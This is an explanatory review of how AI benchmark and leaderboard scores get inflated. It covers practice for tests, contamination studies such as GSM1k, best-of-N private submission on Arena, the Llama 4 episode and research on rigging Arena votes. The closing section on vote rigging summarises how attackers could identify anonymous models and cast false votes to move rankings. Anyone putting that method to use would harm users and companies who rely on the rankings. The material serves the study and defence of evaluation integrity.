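Suppose company A has a better model than company B, first place is worth 10 more than second, and overtaking A costs B 2. If neither company practises for the test, B can gain 10 by spending 2 on practice. A then practises enough to regain the lead. They may swap places several times, until overtaking again would bring B's total cost above 10. B then stops practising. A would now keep its lead without practising, so it stops too, which gives B a reason to start again.

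If the contest settles, the better models rank higher. While it continues, a weaker model may be ahead for a time because its developer practised more recently or harder. Chen and colleagues think this is most likely on benchmarks where models have nearly equal scores, such as an old one that they all find easy or a new one that they all find very hard. Their proof covers developers who choose a fixed amount of practice, and doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which they choose the amount at random. They also didn't measure what a place on a leaderboard is worth to a company, so the proof can't establish that any particular leaderboard is unstable.

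In the game, the operator also has a remedy called tune-before-test, which gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before the test. Models that have already had this training gain little from more of it, so earlier private training gives less of an advantage and overtaking another model takes more training. Chen and colleagues tried this with five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and assumed that the larger models were better. They used a benchmark called WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared training, one model could overtake another with 18 extra training steps, each using eight examples. After 3,000 steps of shared training, overtaking would have taken 384,668 extra steps.

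The larger figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps the researchers ran, so only the direction of the change is reliable. But much less shared practice might be enough. If a higher place were worth running 1,000 steps, the same curves imply that about four steps of shared practice would deter the easiest overtaking. The method takes extra computing, and it may reward a model for learning quickly during the evaluation rather than for what it could already do. An operator would also need a way to train each model, and companies that keep their models private would have to provide one.

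### How much of a benchmark must a developer learn?

Some leaderboards combine many sets of questions, so a developer who cheats by training on a few of them may still not reach first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many sets a developer would have to train on to reach the top. It treats the question sets as voters and the models as candidates, so training on a set is like bribing a voter.

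If the leaderboard uses a simple average, the best strategy is to train on the sets where the model can gain the most points. A model that trails the leader by an average of 10 points across 57 subjects has to make up 570 points in total. If it scores 60 on each of its weakest subjects and training would raise those scores to 100, it needs to train on 15 of them to close the gap.

The researchers did this calculation for 22 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 reasoning tasks. They compared four ways of combining the results: the average score, the median score, a majority rule and the mean win rate. Under the majority rule, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the sets. The mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each set, averaged over all the sets. The table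 shows how many sets the typical model would have needed.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Cheating is more likely to lift a model to first place if the model is already near the top, because its score has less far to rise. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14 per cent) could have reached the top of an average-score ranking by training on five subjects or fewer. Only one could have done so in a ranking by mean win rate.

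These figures assume that training on a set produces a perfect score, which makes rigging look easier than it is. They also assume that training on one set doesn't help with any other, which may make it look harder. They aren't evidence that any developer has rigged a ranking this way. Another drawback of mean win rate is that a model's rank can change when somebody adds or removes another model. Partly for that reason, the operators of HELM, the evaluation project that supplied the MMLU scores, replaced mean win rate with an average score in one of their newer leaderboards in 2025.

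### Specialising without any leak

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026) that developers will narrow their training to the kinds of task a leaderboard publishes "even with perfect contamination controls", which would keep every test question out of the training data. Suppose a leaderboard tests coding and mathematics in English, while many people need a model that gives safe medical advice in Swahili. A developer rewarded only for the published score has no reason to spend money on improving that advice.

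Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters to society, no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the model that would serve society best. The proof shows that the guarantee fails in some possible case, but doesn't establish how much people lose in practice. The loss could be limited, because training a model to code may also make it better at other things, and companies have customers who will complain about failures that no leaderboard measures. The researchers propose drawing the test tasks at random from a private collection, so that developers have to prepare broadly.

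This argument is about the second half of Campbell's law, distortion of the process. In the game that Chen and colleagues analysed, practice wastes money but does not change the model's underlying quality. In this argument, the score may be accurate for the tasks it covers while developers neglect everything else. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) takes up a related worry that competition for one ranking on leaderboards based on users' preferences may affect how varied the models are.

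### Testing again with new questions

The most direct way to measure inflation is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and see how far the scores fall. Researchers first did this on a large scale with image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the tests for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that developers had competed on for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and produced 10,000 test images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

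Every model did worse on the new tests, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The fall on ImageNet was equal to about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the fourth-best came first, but the two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old test.

Recht and colleagues split the fall into three possible parts: chance, adaptation to the old test, and a difference in difficulty between the tests. Chance could account for only a point or two. If adaptation were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because their developers had had more opportunities to tune them to the old images. Instead they tended to lose less. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly

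new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. When the researchers kept only the easiest new images, the original scores came back almost exactly. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the progress had been real.

Their argument against adaptation is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on measuring the fall in percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while a weaker model's rose from 14.4 to 26.9 per cent, which is less than double. The best model therefore had the larger relative increase in errors. The stable ranking of the models doesn't depend on which measure is used, and it is the more reliable result.

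A cleaner experiment would split one collection of data at random and keep half of it hidden for years, so that both halves were equally difficult. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, does something close to this. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a competition, and their scores on another part decide the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), and found little sign that entrants had substantially adapted to the visible part. This is reassuring about repeated testing itself, but it is weaker evidence about corruption pressure, because Kaggle's entrants won nothing for a high visible score, whereas an AI company can put one in a product announcement.

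Language models raised a new problem because their training data might contain the test itself. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had people write 2,108 new problems without help from AI. Reviewers discarded those with errors or disputed answers, and the researchers removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k. The remaining 1,205 problems made up a new test called GSM1k.

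They checked that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k's publication did about equally well on both tests.

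The models with the largest drops scored 8 per cent lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models that were better at predicting the text of the old questions, as they would be if they had been trained on them, also tended to show bigger drops, with a correlation of about 0.6. But even the models with the most inflated scores had real ability, and Phi-2, which dropped by 6 per cent, still solved more than half of the new problems.

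Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models' scores held up. Their developers may have been more careful to keep the test out of training, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The inflation formula also supports the second, since a model that can solve 95 per cent of the problems unaided could gain at most 5 points, even if it had memorised every answer. GSM1k therefore shows that the leading models' scores were roughly right, but not that their developers had kept the test out of training.

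Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that the models' developers had mainly been gaming the test. That may be true, but models near the top of a ranking are also more likely to have had their scores raised by an accidental leak of test questions.

New questions of the same kind also cannot show whether a model has practised for that type of question, because a model that has practised on thousands of arithmetic word problems will do well on both GSM1k and GSM8k. To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave models the same task-specific training before comparing them, the procedure that Chen and colleagues later analysed as a game. Newer models had been beating older ones that used similar amounts of computing, but most of that advantage disappeared after equal practice. This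 is better evidence than GSM1k that practice can change how models compare, even when no test question has leaked.

### Benchmarks that companies publicise

Another way to look for practice is to compare the benchmarks companies boast about with those they ignore. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a statistical model that puts many benchmarks on one scale. It predicts each score as

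score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks.

They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever publicly reported a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine publicised benchmarks and ten unpublicised ones. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, that corresponds to a score about 3 percentage points higher in the middle of the range.

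To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues repeated the comparison on many random divisions of the benchmarks. Between 10 and 37 per cent of these divisions produced a gap at least as large, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimised for benchmarks or reported them strategically.

However, nineteen benchmarks are too few to reveal a small effect. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, the average result implies that only a gap of at least roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units would have counted as significant. The paper puts overall progress at 0.55 units a year, so a boost from practice equal to four or five months of progress could easily have gone undetected. The researchers also left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many specialised programs built around models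 for SWE-bench Verified. That was sensible for estimating general capability, but it removed some of the most likely cases of inflation.

The definition of "optimized-for" also blurs the comparison. A company may report a score without having trained for the benchmark, or train for a benchmark and never report the result. Once one company has reported a benchmark, it counts as publicised for every model, including those of companies that ignored it. GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, is in the unpublicised group. Yet Google's Gemini models did better on it than their general capability predicted, and several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse, so companies evidently specialise in ways they don't announce.

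A more basic problem is that the formula can detect practice only if it helped some models more than others. If practice raised every model's effective capability on a benchmark by the same amount, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall and the capability estimates would hardly change. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the research, and two of the five authors work there. The funding is a reason to want an independent repetition, but the limits of the method matter more. The result is evidence against very uneven practice among the main developers, but it leaves open how much they may all have inflated their scores.

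### Close races and fast progress

Inflated scores are less of a problem for a company choosing between two models than for a hospital deciding whether a model is accurate enough to read scans. The company needs to know which model is better, and the old ImageNet test ranked models correctly even though they scored more than ten points higher on it than on the new one. The hospital needs an accurate score, because even the best model may be too inaccurate to use.

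Models are improving despite both problems. Ho and colleagues estimated the progress of the best models at 0.55 units a year, rising to nearly 0.7 after a speed-up in 2024. The estimate barely changed when they dropped benchmarks at random, so no single contaminated test can explain it. Their capability scores also closely predicted a separate measure, the length of the software tasks that models can complete, which grows seven- to eightfold with a year's progress. SWE-bench Verified alone predicted task length worse than a simple average would have. Models have continued to improve quickly in 2026, and a gap of 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress, is too small to explain these gains.

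In late 2025 the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, so even an advantage of 0.12 units could have moved one of them up several places, possibly to first. A higher place is probably worth most at the top of the ranking.

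## Submitting many versions and publishing the best

When models' scores are close, a company can move up the rankings without extra training by testing several versions of its model and publishing only the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-N submission, where N is the number of versions. It works because scores are noisy, so the highest of several is partly the result of luck. The main dispute about it concerns Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes.

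### How Arena turns votes into scores

The simplest score would be the share of votes a model wins, but that would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that allows for each opponent's strength. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(b − a)/400</sup>)

Models with equal scores should each win half the votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains that a 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of votes, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. Arena's software finds the set of scores that makes the actual votes most likely. It can compare two models that have never met, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula predicts that A will usually beat C. Arena originally used Elo, the chess rating system,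 which gives recent results more weight. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) confirms that the current software uses Bradley–Terry and has kept only Elo's scale.

Another group of voters would have produced slightly different scores. After about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 10 points, and halving that error takes four times as many votes.

A 10-point difference matters much more to a ranking than to a user, since a model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4 per cent of the votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model has a 58 per cent win rate against the 20th-ranked model. By the formula, that is a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place, so an error of 10 points could move a model three places.

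### The case against Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. They collected records of two million head-to-head comparisons, which Arena calls battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled live battles between January and March 2025 to find models that companies were testing under code names. They found 27 from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the small company Reka and none from university laboratories. Meta, which ran its tests shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, had another 16 versions on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43.

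Arena didn't require companies to publish the scores of these private versions. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores, so they had no direct evidence that Meta had published its highest-scoring version. Instead, they ran an experiment to find out how much a company could gain by choosing which version to publish.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a test in March 2025 in which researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the Canadian developer Cohere, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

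Private testing also gives a company data, because a company that runs its own model for Arena receives every question users ask the model. More versions receive more questions. Singh and colleagues increased their share of the questions from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent by going from one version to three. The questions are useful because users repeat them. Of the questions users asked in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came up again word for word in January.

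To see what a developer could do with such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one small model, with the same amount of training for each. Arena conversations made up none of the training examples for the first version, 30 per cent for the second and 70 per cent for the third. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each version against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The three versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the comparisons. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which has little in common with Arena, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent.

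If voters had the same preferences as GPT-4o, the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale, far more than any plausible gain from luck. But a large company would probably gain less, because it already has many other conversations to train on.

Singh and colleagues also objected to the way Arena retired models. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models this way can distort the ranking because users' questions change over time. Russian questions rose from 1 per cent in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024, and a model that was good at Russian but left early would never have benefited from that rise. The practice affected 88 to 89 per cent of open models and 80 per cent of proprietary ones.

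Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and Cohere competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed that some of them had submitted models to Arena and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models. Arena also has a commercial interest because, according to its *FAQ*, it funds itself by selling evaluations to businesses and model developers.

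### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators, whose company was then called LMArena, welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed most of the main findings.

LMArena pointed out that the two identical copies' scores had overlapping error margins of about 21 points either way, which Singh and colleagues had left out of an earlier version of their paper. If they are the usual 95 per cent margins, two copies of one model would differ by about 12 points on average, and by 17 or more about a quarter of the time. The result was therefore ordinary luck, as LMArena said. But that luck put four places between the copies, and a company that publishes only the higher score keeps the advantage.

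The margins for the two versions of the larger model also overlap, but by the same calculation, chance alone would produce a 38-point gap only about three times in a hundred. Voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

Singh and colleagues also simulated best-of-N submission, and LMArena objected that the result depended entirely on the assumed variation between versions. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. These figures can't both be right for the same family of models, because testing more versions should raise the expected best score.

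In its own simulation with real Arena data and identical models, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is believable because, with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is a little over 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

However, companies don't usually test 50 identical models. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that Singh and colleagues confused luck with real differences between versions. It argues that real differences are "not a problem", because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

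The training experiment used no human voters. It scored models on ArenaHard, which has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, and LMArena said that results from such a test didn't support any claim about Arena scores. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's. That is a good reason to expect some gain on Arena too, but a correlation among existing models doesn't show how human voters would respond to a model trained on Arena's data.

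LMArena said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its systems could handle. Large laboratories submitted more because they built more. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism. But Singh and colleagues had learned that some companies were testing several versions at once only by talking to the organisers, after asking about sampling in November 2024. LMArena also promised to say explicitly that everyone could do this, which suggests that its earlier wording wasn't clear enough.

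LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8 per cent for open models' share of the leaderboard and said the true figure was 40.9 per cent. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9 per cent of Arena's data to fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent to open-weight models, which people can download without getting the training data or code. Together these make 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

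### How much of the gain is luck?

Both sides are partly right about the size of the gain, because luck disappears when new people vote and real differences don't. Suppose that luck gives each score a standard error of σ points, and that the versions' true scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of τ points. If both follow bell curves, the best of N versions will on average have a published score above the family's true average by

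m<sub>N</sub> × √(σ² + τ²)

where m<sub>N</sub> is how far the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve usually lies above the middle. For 27 versions, m<sub>N</sub> is about 2.0. The share of the advantage that remains after a completely new set of votes is

τ² ÷ (σ² + τ²)

If Meta's 27 versions had been identical (τ = 0), with a standard error of 10 points, the top scorer would have scored about 20 points too high, and new votes would have removed the whole gain. If the versions' true scores had also varied by 10 points (τ = 10), the winner would have looked about 28 points better than average. Half of that would have been luck, so the winner would have kept about 14 points after new votes. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of versions.

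| Versions tested | Identical versions: gain at first | Identical versions: gain after new votes | Differing versions: gain at first | Differing versions: gain after new votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 0 | 28 | 14 |
| 50 | 22 | 0 | 32 | 16 |

The first few extra versions bring most of the benefit, so the limit of three versions at a time that Singh and colleagues suggested would reduce the gain but not remove it. Places in the ranking are about three points apart, so the lasting 14 points would move the model up four or five places, but they would raise its win rate against an average version only from 50 to 52 per cent.

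These figures assume that luck affects each version's score independently. That is reasonable on Arena, where different people ask each version different questions, but less so on a fixed benchmark, where closely related models tend to get the same questions right. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) makes this point and finds that hidden selection matters for only a small subset of the gaps that would otherwise look clear. If the scores of related versions had a correlation of 0.75, the gain from choosing the best would be half as large as with independent scores.

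LMArena's reply is strongest if the company releases the version that won, because its customers then get a model that voters prefer to the average version it submitted. A competitor that entered only one version may rank lower despite having a better family of models, but the ranking would still be correct for the two models on sale.

### Better models or a better fit to voters?

The lasting 14 points measure what Arena's voters prefer, which may differ from what a model's other users need. A version could keep its lead because it reasons better or because it writes in a way that Arena's voters like. New votes on Arena can't show which, because the new voters share the old voters' tastes. If general quality and appeal to these voters contributed equally and independently to the real differences between versions, 7 of the 14 points would come from appeal to these voters.

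Singh and colleagues' training experiment gives some support to the explanation based on fit. The model's win rate on Arena-style questions more than doubled, while its MMLU score stayed about the same. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which practice at conversation is unlikely to improve much. The model may have become more helpful in ways a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure.

In August 2024 Arena published an analysis that adjusted its scores for the length and formatting of answers, and the order of the models changed noticeably. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. Style had therefore accounted for part of some models' scores. A clear layout can help the reader, but it is little indication of whether the answer is correct.

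Some experienced users had noticed the same mismatch. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, became suspicious when a Gemini model led the ranking by a wide margin but did badly in his own use. Claude 3.5, which he considered one of the best models for everyday work, ranked much lower. One person's experience is weak evidence against thousands of votes, but it agrees with Arena's own analysis.

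### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, one of its models, Maverick, went straight to second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version that earned this rank, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled the ranked version experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model. They soon noticed that the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on Arena.

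AiNews reported that Meta told the news site TechCrunch it often tried out different variants, and that Meta described this one as "optimized for conversationality". A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4's scores, according to Neowin.

Arena accepted some of the blame but put more of it on Meta. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was a version customised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the answers, promised to tighten its rules, and added the downloadable version to the site.

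The downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025), which cautioned that many scores were very close and that some older models ranked above widely used models from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from many benchmarks, ranked the released model 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time. The two lists cover different models, so the ranks aren't directly comparable, but neither puts the model near the top.

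The 2nd and 32nd places went to two different models, so the fall between them doesn't measure what Meta gained by testing 27 versions. The experimental version may have deserved second place by the voters' standards. Its ranking was misleading because customers couldn't get that version, and more votes for it would not have corrected this.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later went further than the company had. As he was leaving Meta, he told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, a report on the interview, adds that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This differs from choosing which benchmarks to publish because it can make customers think that one model has strengths that Meta had spread over several.

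*The Benchmark Trap* treats LeCun's remark as an admission of manipulation. The remark is important evidence because it came from a senior employee and agrees with what users had found on Arena. But LeCun said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements about the company's direction. His account doesn't establish who made the decision, which other benchmarks it affected, or by how many points.

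He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. The prospect of a high rank had created pressure to improve the number, but being caught had serious consequences. When Meta published strong results for a new model, Muse Spark, a year later, Fortune (2026) still made its favourable verdict conditional on independent tests.

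### What Arena's rules now allow

Arena still lets developers test several versions in private, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no fixed limit on how many. The developer receives the results privately and may withdraw a version before the test is complete. Arena has therefore not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, to publish every score permanently. Private tests are common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and evaluated more than 400 public ones.

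The rules are stricter once a model is public. The developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score once testing is complete. Arena can also publish a score shortly before a model's general release, but the developer must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it is retested. This addresses what happened with Llama 4.

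Arena has also dealt with some of the complaints about retired models and unequal testing. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised a public list of retired models from June 2025, and in July 2025 Arena began giving more weight to battles between models that appear less often.

Arena labels some scores as preliminary to account for luck. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it had promised to do this when a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, and to keep the label until the released model had 2,000 new votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the rule it introduced in September 2025 is broader and applies to any model that a company tested anonymously before release. However, the label now lasts until there are "enough" new votes, with no stated number.

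How well this works depends on what Arena does with the old votes. Suppose the best of 27 identical models scores 20 points too high after 1,200 votes. If Arena discards those votes at release and uses only new ones, the expected gain is zero. If it keeps them and adds 1,200 new ones, about 10 points remain, and reducing the gain to 2 points takes 10,800 new votes in total. Under its policy, Arena promises to collect new votes but not to discard the old ones. It can discard votes, because in July 2026 it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes cast from July 1 onward.

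Hays and colleagues consider private testing harmless in this respect if the votes from it don't count towards the public ranking. It can even help, because a developer learns which of its models is better. Counting those votes would do the most harm at launch, when the score is most inflated and a company is most likely to advertise it.

### When it pays to submit copies

A company can also benefit from luck without hiding anything, by entering several near-identical models in the public ranking. Hays and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model in which every entry is public and a company profits when one of its models comes first in a ranking. There may be several such rankings, including ones for open-weight or cheap models. They favoured Arena by assuming that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, which rules out vote rigging.

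Submitting an extra copy of a model gives the company another chance to be lucky, which Hays and colleagues call the lottery-ticket effect. It also adds a competitor, which slightly changes every other model's score and may help or hurt the company. They proved that the first effect outweighs the second when there are enough models and votes, provided that the copied model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking the company cares about. Copying is pointless if the model can't win or the company is already sure of first place.

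In the simplest case, ten companies each enter one equally good model, and each company has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36 per cent chance.

Hays and colleagues then estimated the effect using figures from Arena. They treated the scores published on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality, simulated votes, and repeated the process with one to five extra copies of each model. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes, such as the coding leaderboard, where each pair of models had been compared 30 times or fewer. Models with many close rivals gained the most.

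The simulation shows what companies could gain by entering copies of a model, but it isn't evidence that any company has done so for this purpose. Arena lists some models more than once, such as Claude Opus 5 at its "high" and "max" settings. The settings may differ in quality, and users have good reason to want both scores, but chance also affects each score separately.

Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that removes most of the advantage. Each company must rank its own models, and no model may then finish with a higher score than one its company ranked above it:

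corrected score = the lowest of the model's own score and the scores of all models its company ranked above it

Suppose Cohere had entered its two identical copies under this rule and named one as its favourite. If the favourite scored 1069 and the other 1052, both scores would stand. If the scores were reversed, the rule would lower the other copy's score to 1052. Cohere's best score would always be the favourite's, so entering a second copy wouldn't give it another chance at a higher score. The rule would work even if Arena didn't know that the models were identical.

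Extra copies still slightly affect the other models' scores, so the protection isn't perfect. Hays and colleagues proved that the most a company could gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would halve it. They also proved that if companies rank their models correctly, the rule can't increase the largest error in the scores.

Companies may not rank their models correctly. Suppose a company has a slightly better proprietary model that can't win the overall ranking, and an open-weight model that could win the open-weight one. If it honestly ranks the proprietary model first, an unlucky score for that model would drag down the open-weight model too, so the company has an incentive to put the open-weight model first. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each leaderboard, which removes this incentive. To handle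 honest mistakes, they suggest ignoring the company's order when two models' error margins don't overlap.

The rule covers only models that enter the public ranking. A company that tests 27 versions privately and enters one has nothing to rank, so Arena would still have to leave the private votes out of the public score. The rule also would not stop a company from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters, since it could name that version as its favourite.

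## How public votes can be rigged or courted

In 1976 Campbell predicted that if governments used opinion surveys to judge their programmes, people with something to gain would campaign for favourable answers, and some would try "ballot-box stuffing". Arena is a survey of this kind, since anyone can vote and a high ranking brings a company publicity. A dishonest voter can stuff the ballot box by always choosing the same model, whatever it answers, while a developer can campaign lawfully by building a model that voters will like.

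### How many false votes it takes

Models on Arena are anonymous, so a dishonest voter must first work out which one wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models and could recognise most models' answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

Several groups have estimated how many false votes it would take to change a model's rank. Huang's group used about 1.7 million past votes, as did Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Fleisig and colleagues, in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used 57,477 votes on 64 models. All four studies altered copies of the vote records,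 not the live ranking.

| Study | False votes | Share of all votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 322 to 1,236 added | 0.02–0.07% | Moved each model in 2nd to 5th place up one place |
| Huang and colleagues | 3,127 added | 0.2% | Moved the 5th-placed model to 1st |
| Min and colleagues | 20,000 added | 1.2% | Moved models up about 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Under 2,000 added | Under 2% | Moved many models up 2 or 3 places |
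| Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 10,000 added | Up to 10% | Moved models up as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 by more than 10 |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 3 reversed | 0.005% | Changed the top model |

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that altering three of 57,477 votes would change the top model, which mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. The researchers picked the most influential votes after seeing all of them, and a real voter can't reverse other people's votes. When they required a change of places to exceed the margins of error, they needed about 13 times as many alterations on average. Close rankings that aren't based on votes can also be fragile, since the researchers found that reversing 15 of 109,892 basketball results would change the top team.

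The figures from Huang and colleagues count only votes in battles that include the chosen model. With 129 models, that model appears in about one battle in 65, so an attacker would have to ask about 206,000 questions to cast the 3,127 votes, which is much harder to hide.

### How a vote between two other models helps a third

Min and colleagues avoided this waste by using every battle, including those without the chosen model. This works because the Bradley–Terry formula calculates all the scores together. Suppose model B is just above model A. A false vote for model C over B lowers B's score, and enough such votes put A ahead. A vote that makes C look stronger can also raise A's own score if A has often beaten C, because those wins then count as wins over a stronger model.

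The more votes a model already has, the less each new vote changes its score. If a model has 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, each extra loss lowers its score by about 0.3 points, so ten false votes would erase a three-point lead. If it has 20,000 votes, it would take about 170.

In one of Min and colleagues' simulations, false votes between other models raised the chosen model five or six places, from 92nd to 87th or 86th, even though it never appeared in a new battle. The headline figure of ten places should be treated with caution, because these simulations assumed that the attacker always knew which models were answering, and the models that rose were mostly far from the top, where a few places bring little publicity. In a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to guess the models' identities. The average gain was about five places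 for an attacker who had the past votes and three for one who had only the public scores.

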